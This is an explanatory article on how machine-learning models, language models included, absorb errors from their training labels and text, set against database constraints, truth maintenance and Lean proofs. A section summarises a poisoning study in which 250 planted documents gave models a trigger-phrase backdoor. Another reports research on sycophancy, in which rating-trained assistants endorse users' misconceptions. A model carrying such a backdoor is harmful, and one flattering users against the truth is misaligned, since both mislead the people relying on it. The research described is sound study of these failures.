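# How learned models inherit errors in their training data, and how to assess the reliability of sources

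## Why a trained model repeats the errors in its data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its makers collect a dataset and run a training procedure on it to produce a system that answers questions about cases outside the dataset, such as whether an email is spam, whether a patient has cancer, or which word comes next in a sentence. People label the examples, websites publish them, sensors log them, and other models now generate many of them. Some of the examples are wrong, and ordinary training treats them exactly like the right ones.

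Whether a model repeats the errors in its training data depends largely on how those errors are distributed. A model can sometimes learn to give correct answers from a dataset in which most of the labels are wrong, but it can also reproduce a mistake that affects only one example in a thousand. This follows from what training optimises, as a short calculation shows.

### Recorded labels, true labels and kinds of error

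A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Each of its training examples pairs an input, such as the text of an email, with a recorded label, which is the answer given in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. The true label is the correct answer. Label noise is the disagreement between recorded and true labels across a dataset, and a source is whoever or whatever supplied a label or statement. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) use cancer detection as an example in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. The true label, whether a patient has cancer, is hidden. The training data contain biomarkers and a doctor's diagnosis, which is sometimes wrong. The model learns to predict the diagnosis because that is the only label in the data.

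Errors in labels can be random or systematic. Nothing in the example predicts a random error, such as a slip of the labeller's finger. A systematic error recurs on examples of a recognisable kind, so a model can learn it like any other pattern. For example, annotators may label photographs of a woman in a lab coat "nurse" more often than "doctor" or "chemist", according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Many real errors fall between the two, such as those of a labeller who is careful with sharp photographs but guesses at blurry ones.

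A dataset can also mislead a model when every label is correct, if the cases collected are unrepresentative. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, contains so many pictures of cooked crabs that a model could learn to associate crabs with dinner plates. In a more serious case, scans showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older machines, so models learn to associate the disease with the digital signature of an old scanner. The diagnoses may all be right, and the link does exist in the data, but it fails in a hospital where sick and healthy patients are scanned on the same machine.

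The observed text or measurement can also contain errors, such as a misread digit in a scanned invoice or a wrong date in an encyclopedia. For a classifier, these are errors in the input, but a language model's training text is both the input and the answer to learn, so the calculation below also applies to language models.

### What the loss teaches

A classifier takes an input and assigns a probability to each class. The probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less arbitrary. Training repeatedly runs examples through the model, computes a penalty (the loss) for each, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

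The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training can lower the total penalty only by putting more probability on the recorded labels. Since the probabilities for one input add up to 1, this takes probability away from the other labels, including the true one when the recorded label is wrong.

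Now suppose the dataset contains many examples that are alike in every respect the model can use, but with different recorded labels. Let q(k) be the share of them with recorded label k, and p(k) the probability the model gives to k. The average loss over these examples is

−Σ q(k) log p(k)

which splits into two parts:

−Σ q(k) log q(k) + Σ q(k) log [q(k) / p(k)]

The first part, the entropy of the recorded labels, depends only on the data, so adjusting the model does not change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the recorded labels. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), three classes have true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and only a prediction of exactly those values minimises the expected loss. Statisticians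 call such a loss "proper".

The proportions of the recorded labels have a history of their own. An input has some true label j, and then a source, looking at that input, writes down k. Adding up over every possible true label gives the central formula:

P(recorded = k | input) = Σ over j of P(recorded = k | true = j, input) × P(true = j | input)

The last factor is what the user of the model wants to know. The factor before it describes the labelling habits of the sources. These habits form the transition matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded one, which some correction methods try to estimate and undo. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula as a matrix product. Training with cross-entropy on enough data moves the model's output towards the left-hand side, which is the whole sum. Training can't separate the two factors,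 because any combination of habits and true probabilities with the same sum produces the same loss.

### A spam filter trained on clicks

Suppose a spam filter learns from the messages its users mark as spam. Its training data includes 100 nearly identical order confirmations from the same shop, all legitimate. Users marked 30 of them as spam anyway, and nothing in the messages distinguishes those 30 from the other 70.

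If the filter gives each such message a spam probability of p, its average loss over the hundred is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). The slope of this curve, −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.30, where the loss is 0.61. A filter that gave these messages a spam probability of 0.01 would be much closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.39, more than twice as high, so continued training would move its estimate away from the truth and toward 0.30.

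If the filter chooses the more probable class, it correctly delivers the confirmations, but the spam probability it gives them is still too high, since none of the hundred was spam. That error would matter to a provider that blocks everything above 0.25, perhaps for children's accounts, because it would block all the confirmations.

If users had marked 70 of the 100 messages, the loss would be lowest at 0.70 and the decision would be wrong as well. More data of the same kind would not help, because 7,000 marks on 10,000 messages would give the same 0.70, only more precisely.

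Click data of this quality is plausible. Sculley and Cormack (2008) observed in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* that filters reached near-perfect results in evaluations with perfectly accurate labels, but real users' feedback is often mistaken, inconsistent or deliberately false. They found that such feedback can do real harm to filters.

Some of the 30 marks may not be errors. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that some users reasonably regard as spam and others as good mail. For a newsletter like this, 0.30 may accurately reflect the share of recipients who don't want it. The confirmation that 30 people misfiled and the newsletter that 30 people dislike have identical labels in the data, so the model makes identical predictions for them. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the dataset, such as who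 the users are or what the sender sent.

### When random errors leave the answer intact

A filter that picks the more probable of two classes still classifies a kind of message correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels for that kind are wrong. If there are more classes, it can be correct even when a much larger share of the labels is wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly among the wrong classes.

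Suppose there are K classes, and the source writes a wrong label with probability α, choosing evenly among the K − 1 wrong ones. For an input with one correct label, the recorded labels then contain the true class with probability 1 − α and each wrong class with probability α/(K − 1). The true class remains the most probable as long as

1 − α > α/(K − 1), which is the same as α < (K − 1)/K

If wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes, the true class remains the most common label until the share of wrong labels reaches 50 per cent for two classes, 90 per cent for ten, or 99.9 per cent for a thousand. With ten classes and 80 per cent of labels wrong, the true class still has 20 per cent of the labels, while each of the other nine has about 9 per cent.

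The threshold is the error rate at which the labels become purely random. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives an equivalent description of this noise, in which each label has some probability of being replaced by a random draw from all K classes. On average, one draw in K returns the correct label, so even when every label is replaced, only (K − 1)/K of them are wrong. Peng and Jin (2025) note in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* that at exactly this error rate, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones. At any lower rate, they still carry some.

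Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend the result to inputs that are themselves ambiguous. Putting evenly spread errors into the central formula gives

P(recorded = k | input) = (1 − αK/(K − 1)) × P(true = k | input) + α/(K − 1)

Below the threshold, the multiplier is positive, so the classes keep their order, and the most probable class among the true labels is also the most probable among the recorded ones. But the probabilities all move towards 1/K, so a model trained on such data will be underconfident even when its top prediction is right.

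All this depends on assumptions that real datasets violate. One is that each input has a single correct label. When an input doesn't, the formula still preserves the order of the classes, but the top-ranked class is only the most common answer, as with the newsletter.

The result also needs ample data. In the ten-class case above, twenty similar examples would contain about four correct labels, and one of the nine wrong classes would often match or outnumber the true one by chance. Priebe and colleagues prove their theorem for a dataset that grows without limit.

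The model must also average over similar examples instead of memorising each one. A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, even labels assigned at random, and it then gives the wrong label for each mislabelled example. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points to earlier image classifiers that fitted small datasets exactly and gave poor probabilities. Large language models often pass over their enormous training sets only once, which brings them closer to the ideal case. A model can also be too simple to represent the right proportions. The paper constructs a distribution on which logistic regression, a simple method, gets the probabilities badly wrong even at its lowest possible loss.

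The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes. If every mislabelled example of one class gets the same wrong label, Oyen and colleagues put the tipping point at an error rate of one half, however many classes there are. With two classes and unequal error rates, the model can become less accurate even when both rates are below one half. Suppose users mark 30 per cent of good mail as spam and 10 per cent of spam as good. By a result that Priebe and colleagues cite from earlier work, the filter's eventual error rate can then be up to twice the lowest attainable. The extra mistakes occur on ambiguous messages, where the unequal error rates are enough to change which label is more common.

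Errors that depend on the input are even worse, because the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether any particular answer is right. If a training set of 100,000 messages includes the 70 mismarked order confirmations and is otherwise correctly labelled, its error rate is 0.07 per cent, but a filter that fits the data well still sends that shop's confirmations to the spam folder. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without some further assumption about how the errors arose, no training method that uses only the recorded labels can guarantee the right answer for inputs whose most probable recorded label differs from their most probable true label.

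### Language models: writers in the place of labellers

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the input is the preceding text in an existing passage, and the recorded label is the token that actually came next, so nobody has to supply labels. The loss is again cross-entropy, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. It is the sum, over every position in the passage, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label.

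Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe pretraining as a classification problem. They group together every occurrence of the same context in a corpus and use the proportions of the words that followed it as the target. Long contexts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice a model has to pool similar contexts, much as the spam filter pools similar messages.

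Suppose 100 documents contain the phrase "a goldfish's memory lasts three", and 70 of them continue with "seconds", repeating a popular myth, while 30 continue with "months". The loss is lowest when the model gives "seconds" a probability of 0.70. In the central formula, the true answer is fixed, and the factor for the sources' habits describes what people write about goldfish. The loss is the same whether a writer believed the myth or repeated it as a joke.

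The generous threshold for many classes helps little here, even though a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, because people who are wrong about goldfish memory give the same wrong answer, "seconds". A shared misconception needs only to outnumber the correct answer. Language models also often choose their words by sampling, which means drawing each one at random according to the predicted probabilities. A classifier that picks the most probable answer can still be right every time when it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.30, but a language model that samples from its unaltered probabilities would give that wrong answer in roughly three replies out of ten.

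In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do not formally analyze how pretrained models repeat errors in their data, because they consider the parallel with classifiers obvious. Their theorems show that a model pretrained on an error-free corpus would still make errors, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it states. A false answer from a language model therefore does not prove that its training data contained the error.

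The training loss compares the model's probabilities with the word on the page, whether or not the text is true. If a corpus solves each problem once correctly and once incorrectly, a model that reproduces frequencies assigns each solution a probability of 0.5, as Krestnikov (2026) explains in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Actual networks do not always match frequencies exactly, and some favour the correct solution when the errors are random. Later stages of training also reduce some inherited errors, such as the common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that Kalai and colleagues mention. When those stages rely on human ratings or other models' answers, the raters and models are also sources with their own error rates.

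## Judging which errors will be repeated

Someone who finds a mistake in a dataset can make a fair guess at whether the trained model will repeat it by asking whether the input predicts the mistake, how often the mistake occurs among similar examples, and whether the model can memorise it. The model can apply a predictable mistake to new cases, but it can only memorise an unpredictable one example by example, so the effect is mostly limited to those examples. A mistake's frequency among similar examples matters more than its share of the whole dataset, as the mismarked order confirmations showed.

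Most of the early evidence comes from classifiers with random errors, which are easy to produce: a short script overwrites some of the labels.

### Random labels and memorisation

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with completely random labels. The networks memorised the labels, but this was of no use on new pictures because random labels contain no pattern to learn. The result was a problem for existing theory, because the same networks do well on new pictures after training on correct labels, and it was unclear why they didn't simply memorise those labels too.

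In the same year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks could reach high accuracy with as many as a hundred noisy examples for every clean one. If there are ten classes and the noisy examples are labelled at random, then of every 101 images of one class, on average 11 will have the correct label and 10 will have each of the wrong ones. A network can detect this small difference if it has enough images.

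A network can memorise random errors or learn the right answer in spite of them, depending partly on how long training lasts. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, observed this in RoBERTa and similar pretrained language models during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When the errors were unrelated to the input, the models at first improved on new examples without learning the errors. Past a certain point, they began to memorise the errors and did worse on new examples.

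The size of the dataset also affects how much harm wrong labels do. Peng and Jin kept the number of correctly labelled images constant and added wrongly labelled ones until half of the labels were wrong, spreading the errors evenly over the other classes. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent. They attribute the small gain to extra computation, because training ran longer as images were added, and report that the model also held up when the amount of training was fixed. On a subset with 100 classes, adding errors in the same way cut accuracy from 64.5 to 45.9 per cent, and on one with ten classes, from 62.3 to 50.8 per cent.

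Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text in which random tokens replaced half of the tokens it had to predict. Its average loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They call this modest, but a rise of 0.72 means that the typical probability of the right token roughly halved. If a model matched the frequencies in this data by giving half of its probability to random tokens, and was otherwise unharmed, its loss would rise by almost the same amount (log 2, or about 0.69). GPT-2 therefore seems to have learned the language nearly as well as it would have from clean text, while also learning the noise rate.

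A system that samples its output at random will sometimes repeat errors that it would avoid by always giving the most probable answer. Peng and Jin trained image generators to produce a picture of a requested class, again with half of the labels wrong. With ten classes, the share of pictures that matched the request fell from 94 to 41 per cent, a little below the 47 per cent expected from sampling in proportion to the labels.

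### Errors that people actually make

Human labellers make systematic errors on recognisable kinds of input. They confuse words that look alike, misread sarcasm and misunderstand the instructions. Many datasets have been labelled more than once, with different degrees of care, and Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used this to experiment with real human errors. Where a less careful label disagreed with the final one, they could restore the less careful label, in as many examples as they liked.

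The mildest of the three methods picks disagreeing labels at random, as if quality control had missed some. Another restores all of one annotator's disagreeing labels before moving on to the next annotator, which imitates a badly trained worker. The hardest uses cases where a majority of the crowd chose a label that differs from the final one.

Chong and colleagues used 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech and which a crowd later marked again. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on versions with error rates from 0 to 20 per cent, then scored each model against the expert labels, to measure true accuracy, and against test labels with the same kind of errors as the training data. Random errors and errors that depended only on the class did little harm to true accuracy. With the crowd's majority errors, true accuracy fell linearly as the error rate rose.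 Accuracy appeared to rise when measured against the flawed test labels, because the model's mistakes matched the errors in those labels and were scored as correct.

Their results show how misleading the measured score can be. With 5 per cent of the milder human errors, the model scored 89.3 per cent on the flawed test and 92.8 on the expert labels. With every crowd-majority disagreement put back, which affected about 20 per cent of the labels, it again scored 89.3 on the flawed test but only 82.0 on the expert labels. A model that copied the crowd perfectly would have scored about 79.5 on the expert labels, so this one had picked up most of the crowd's mistakes.

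An error rate of only 20 per cent can do this because the crowd's errors cluster on certain words, for which the wrong tag is the majority label. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) write in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, a summary for practitioners, that models begin to reproduce patterns of human error at 5 to 15 per cent label noise. Accuracy can still be high when this happens, as the 92.8 per cent above shows. Real datasets can be this noisy, since the estimates the summary cites for the prevalence of label errors run from 1 to 20 per cent.

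The experiment is limited because it used one small dataset and treated the experts' tags as the truth, though parts of speech are partly a matter of convention. But Zhu found something similar with labels from a different source. To save money, developers sometimes label data with simple automatic rules, such as marking every review that contains "great" as positive. The resulting errors depend entirely on the input. Zhu's pretrained models fitted them quickly, often faster than they fitted the correct labels, which makes sense if the rule is simpler than the concept it stands in for. The early phase of training, when a model has not yet fitted random errors, therefore gives little protection against these errors.

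### One consistent mistake against many scattered ones

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (March 2026), Krestnikov argued that when right and wrong answers to the same question are equally common in a text corpus, training favours the right ones as long as the wrong ones have nothing in common. The argument starts from the known equivalence between lowering the cross-entropy loss and finding a shorter description of the training text. Correct solutions to algebra problems all follow the same few rules, which a model can store once. Unrelated mistakes follow no rule, so the model has to store each one separately. But a single false rule, applied throughout, takes no more space to store than a true one, so training does not favour the true rule over it.

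A later version of the preprint keeps the contrast between scattered and consistent errors. It also reports a fault in the original measurement that made the effect look three to four times as large as it was.

The main experiments used small GPT-2-style models, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random condition, the incorrect solution contained a plausible slip at one step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the incorrect solutions to all problems of one type contained the same error, such as expanding a(b + c) into ab + c.

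The original test checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct solution than to one incorrect solution. Suppose a model merely copies the frequencies in its training data, giving 50 per cent probability to the correct solution and 5 per cent to each of ten possible mistakes. The correct solution is more probable than any single mistake, so the model gets a perfect score, even though it is just as likely to make a mistake as to give the correct solution.

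Krestnikov replaced the pairwise test with a measure that adds up the probabilities of the correct solution and every mistake the error generator could have made on a given problem, then calculates the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only copies frequencies now scores 50 per cent. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0 per cent, whereas the correct solution had won 87.4 per cent of the pairwise comparisons. A model of the same size scored 59.4 per cent when trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

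For smaller models, the results differ between the two corpora. On the second, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters. On the first, the three smaller models scored 18.6, 31.6 and 44.1 per cent, all below chance. A model that hasn't mastered the arithmetic spreads its probability over wrong answers whatever its training data were like, so these scores don't show that the models preferred mistakes. Krestnikov checked this by running a related test on models trained only on correct solutions, which should score 100 per cent. The largest scored 99.7 per cent and the smallest 64.1.

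When each type of problem had one consistent false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared. On the second corpus, the largest model gave the correct solution 50.1 per cent, which is what frequency alone would produce. Krestnikov also tested real text by swapping names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme. The models chose the true paragraph over the altered one in 46 to 49 per cent of cases, so they showed no preference for the true version there either.

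One exception comes from a separate series of experiments on how complicated a false rule has to be before a model resists it. The simplest rule stored a single constant. If models don't filter out consistent errors, they should have accepted this rule as readily as the truth, but they still favoured the correct answer 55.6 to 63.0 per cent of the time, depending on their size. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome, so the claim that consistent errors go unfiltered describes most of these experiments but is not yet a general law.

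Random errors are both more varied and harder to predict than coherent ones. A further experiment tried to separate these two properties. Each wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus an offset, and the experiment varied what determined the offset. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, in per cent, for models with 474 million and 3.08 billion parameters. Copying the frequencies would again give 50.

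| What decided the wrong answer | Could the model learn it? | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | No | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| The sum of all the numbers in the problem | No | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| The last digits of three numbers | Partly | 48.8 | not run |
| The last digits of two numbers | Partly | 49.2 | not run |
| The last digit of one number | Yes | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| One rule for every problem | Yes | 49.9 | 49.3 |

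When the mistake was predictable from the problem, the correct answer lost its advantage and fell below 50 per cent. Chong and colleagues found the same dependence on the input in human labels, but here the experimenter controls it. The drop below 50 per cent is hard to interpret because the correct answer still beat the particular mistake used in the corpus, scoring 65 per cent against it at 474 million parameters, and the rest of the loss went to other wrong answers. The saved results can't show whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less confident in the right answer.

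Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version after adopting the new measure. The first was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system gets more complicated. Measured against all possible mistakes, the correct solution's share fell from 47.9 per cent with one false rule to 38.7 per cent with ten. The pairwise test had shown a rise from 46.6 to 88.3 per cent only because the extra rules divided the probability of error among more wrong answers. The second claim was that consistent errors score below chance, a result that arose because the false solutions were a little shorter. The third was that the effect appears at every size of model.

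The remaining effect is a modest preference against unpredictable mistakes in synthetic mathematics. It comes from a single-author preprint whose largest models had only two training runs per condition and saw less than half of their corpus. The measure requires a complete list of possible mistakes, which nobody can write for ordinary prose. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The finding about consistent errors generalizes better, because the pairwise test isn't distorted when each question has only one wrong answer.

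### Frequency, style and planted documents

When Krestnikov made the consistent false solutions more common than the correct ones, the smallest models followed the majority. They preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent were false. Scattered errors had less influence. In a corpus with four different random mistakes for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36 per cent of the probability, although correct solutions made up 20 per cent of the examples.

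Models don't learn equally from all texts, so counting them isn't quite enough. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They wrote two sets of five biographies for each person, and the two sets contradicted each other and differed in style. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on all the biographies and checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability. If style made no difference, each style's version would get the higher probability half of the time.

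Li and colleagues found that a model chose facts written in newspaper style over facts in the style of a novel 63.9 per cent of the time, and over facts in the style of social media 60.7 per cent of the time. It chose correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text 59.5 per cent of the time, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The test sentences were plain and short, so the model might have chosen newspaper style only because it resembled them. To check this, the researchers rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, and the model still chose the newspaper version 64.8 per cent of the time. The preference was stronger in larger models of the same family and varied a good deal between families. Another model, Pythia-6.9B, chose newspapers over social media 77.3 per cent of the time, but spelling hardly affected its choices.

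Li and colleagues suspect that models pick up on any feature of a text that correlates with agreement with other texts. For example, newspapers mostly agree with other texts about the facts, and novels don't. To test this idea, they attributed statements to made-up newspapers and had other texts in the training data support one group of newspapers more often than the other. They then used new facts on which the two groups contradicted each other and no other text supported either. The model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority elsewhere. When both groups had received equal support, it favoured neither.

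A false claim has somewhat less influence than its frequency suggests if it appears in a badly spelled forum post, and more if it appears in a well-edited reference work. A source's mistakes also have more influence if it is right about most other things. These effects are moderate, though, and were found by fine-tuning on invented people, about whom the model knew nothing beforehand.

Experiments with deliberately planted text suggest that models can learn an error even when it makes up a tiny share of their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 documents had a similar effect on all models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text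 as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

This fits the rule that what matters is how frequent an error is among similar examples. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so every text that contained it paired it with the same behavior, and adding clean text on other subjects didn't change that. A common myth is different because it competes with texts that give the right answer. A false statement about an obscure person or product is a closer parallel, since the corpus may contain only a few pages on the subject.

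A few examples also have more influence in fine-tuning, where the whole dataset may be small. In Zhu's machine translation experiments, fine-tuning on 32 good translations produced a better model than using 1,024 of middling quality.

### Labels written by another model

Many developers now use a large language model to label their data, then train a smaller and cheaper classifier on those labels. The large model becomes the source, and its mistakes are usually systematic. If it applies the wrong definition of a category, it mislabels every text for which the difference matters.

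Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared RoBERTa classifiers trained on human reference labels with others trained on labels from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. The source of the labels made almost no difference in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where accuracy was 93.8 per cent with the reference labels and about 93 per cent with either model's. For sorting products into categories, accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent with the reference labels to 92.7 with the larger model's labels and 66.1 with the smaller model's. For identifying political positions in party manifestos, it fell from 83.6 per cent to 71.5 and 66.0 respectively.

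The losses were concentrated in the rarer categories. Lu and Smith checked the mistakes by hand and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly on these categories. An average over all texts partly hides this because most texts fall into the common categories. On the manifestos, a score that gives every category equal weight fell from 79.4 to 41.9 with the smaller labeller, much more than accuracy did.

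More labels of the same kind didn't close the gap. Lu and Smith explain why by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts. If P stands for the true probabilities of the labels, S for the labelling model's and C for the classifier's, then approximately

error ≈ KL(P ‖ S) + average KL(S ‖ C)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch from the loss calculation. The second part is the classifier's failure to imitate its labeller, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The first part is the labeller's own distance from the truth, and the size of the dataset doesn't enter into it. In the experiments, classifiers with model-made labels stopped improving earlier than those with reference labels. They were also less stable. When Lu and Smith repeated the training five times on the manifestos, 82 per cent of the predictions stayed the same with reference labels,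 but only 30 per cent with labels from the larger model.

Both labelling models were small even for their time, and a better one would reduce the first part of the error, as Lu and Smith acknowledge. A classifier can also be more accurate than its labeller when some of the labeller's mistakes are random enough to average out. But a misunderstanding that the labeller applies every time won't average out.

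### Human ratings as labels

Chat models get much of their final behaviour from ratings. Usually, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Each choice is a label that records which answer one person preferred, given what they knew and the few minutes they had. The developers want to know which answer is actually better, which for a factual question mostly means which one is true.

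A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it looks, and may favour one that is confident, detailed or consistent with the rater's existing beliefs. Unlike accidental misclicks, these errors don't average out, because they favour particular features of the text, which the reward model can detect. The model can't distinguish approval of a correct answer from approval of one that only sounded correct, because the label is the same in both cases.

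Training a chat model on human ratings can amplify an error that most raters share. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters believe the goldfish myth and prefer "three seconds" to "months". The usual reward model turns this 60:40 preference into a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the myth. Developers then train the chat model for high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the myth against the correct answer by exp(0.41/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 58, so a model that began with even odds ends up repeating the myth 98 per cent of the time. Pretraining alone would have left the model repeating the myth about as often as it appeared in the texts.

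In chat data, the rater is often the person who asked the question, and people tend to reveal their opinions in their questions. A model trained on these ratings can learn to agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to the views users expressed, including mistaken ones. In a set of human preference data, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a correct one.

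This is good evidence that ratings reward agreement, but weaker evidence that the habit starts with them. People who talk to each other online also tend to agree, so a model can learn some of the habit from ordinary text. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) saw models repeat users' opinions even without training on ratings. The assistants in both studies are also several generations old.

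One reply to this argument is that a model may say what raters like and still represent the truth internally. Raters approve of correct answers most of the time, so a model that has to predict the approval of many people on many subjects could benefit from estimating separately what is true and what each person believes. Krestnikov's review lists some support for this. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements form a simple geometric pattern in a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Burns and colleagues found such patterns without labels for what was true. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported a gap of 40 per cent between what a model's internal state indicated and what it wrote.

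If that holds in general, bad ratings distort a model's answers more than its knowledge, and there may be ways to recover the knowledge. But it is hard to know what the pattern represents. Researchers test these methods on statements whose truth they already know, and most writers believe the truth about most of these statements, so a pattern that tracked common opinion would pass nearly all of the same tests. Truth and common opinion differ only where a misconception is widespread and consistent, and in that situation Krestnikov's models gave the false answer as much probability as the true one. Those experiments measured only the text the models produced and the probability they gave it. Krestnikov left to later work the question of whether the models represented the true and false rules separately, in a way that someone could detect.

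## Learned models compared with systems that check validity

Ordinary training has no step that can reject an example. Many other kinds of software run a validity check, which explicitly tests each entry and rejects those that fail. How much the check guarantees depends on what it compares the entry with. Suppose a museum is recording the dates of a painter who was born in 1910 and died in 1950.

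### A rule in a database

The museum's database has a row for each artist, with columns for the years of birth and death. Its designer has added an integrity constraint (a condition that every row must satisfy) that the year of death may not come before the year of birth. When a clerk submits a row, the database checks its values against this condition. If they violate it, the database rejects the row, returns an error message and leaves the table unchanged.

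Suppose a database records someone who was born in 1910 and died in 1950. If a clerk misreads the birth year as 1990, the system reports an error because the birth would come after the death. If the clerk swaps the last two digits and types 1901, the system accepts it, because the constraint only compares the two years with each other and a life from 1901 to 1950 is possible. Stricter limits help a little, but if the designer also rules out differences of more than 110 years, a death in 1950 still allows 111 birth years, and 110 of them are wrong.

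The constraint also doesn't show which value is wrong. The message would be the same if the clerk had typed the birth year correctly but entered 1905 as the year of death. Sometimes both values are correct. The emperor Augustus was born in 63 BC and died in AD 14, so a table that stores years as plain positive numbers rejects his dates.

### Keeping the reasons for a belief

The constraint does not record why anyone believed the painter was born in 1901. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs that support it.

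Suppose the museum enters two premises, that a parish register gives the painter's birth year as 1901 and that the register is reliable. The system concludes that she was born in 1901, and therefore that she had turned 21 by the end of 1922 and that she was an adult in 1940. A marriage certificate from 1935 separately supports the belief about 1940.

The museum then finds a school record that gives the birth year as 1910. The system has a rule that nobody has two birth years, so it derives a contradiction. It follows the justifications back to the premises and finds that the register and the school record can't both be right. If the museum rejects the register, the system withdraws the year 1901 and whatever depended on it alone, including the belief about 1922. It keeps the belief about 1940 because the marriage certificate still supports it.

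This removes an error thoroughly, but somebody has to decide which premise to give up. If the museum had distrusted the school record instead, the system would have removed the correct year just as thoroughly. Without the school record, the system would not have detected the error.

### Proofs and tests

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The user states a theorem formally, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof. Lean turns the proof into an object that spells out every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and that the whole proof establishes the stated theorem. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

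Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't check that the premises are true, and a user can declare any premise an axiom. Given the premises that the painter was born in 1901 and died in 1950, Lean can prove that she lived to at least 48. The proof is valid, but at least one of the dates must be wrong, because she was at most 40 when she died.

The formal statement can also fail to express what its writer meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they mechanically proved a fault, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Many of the statements appear in several versions, so these counts don't give an error rate.

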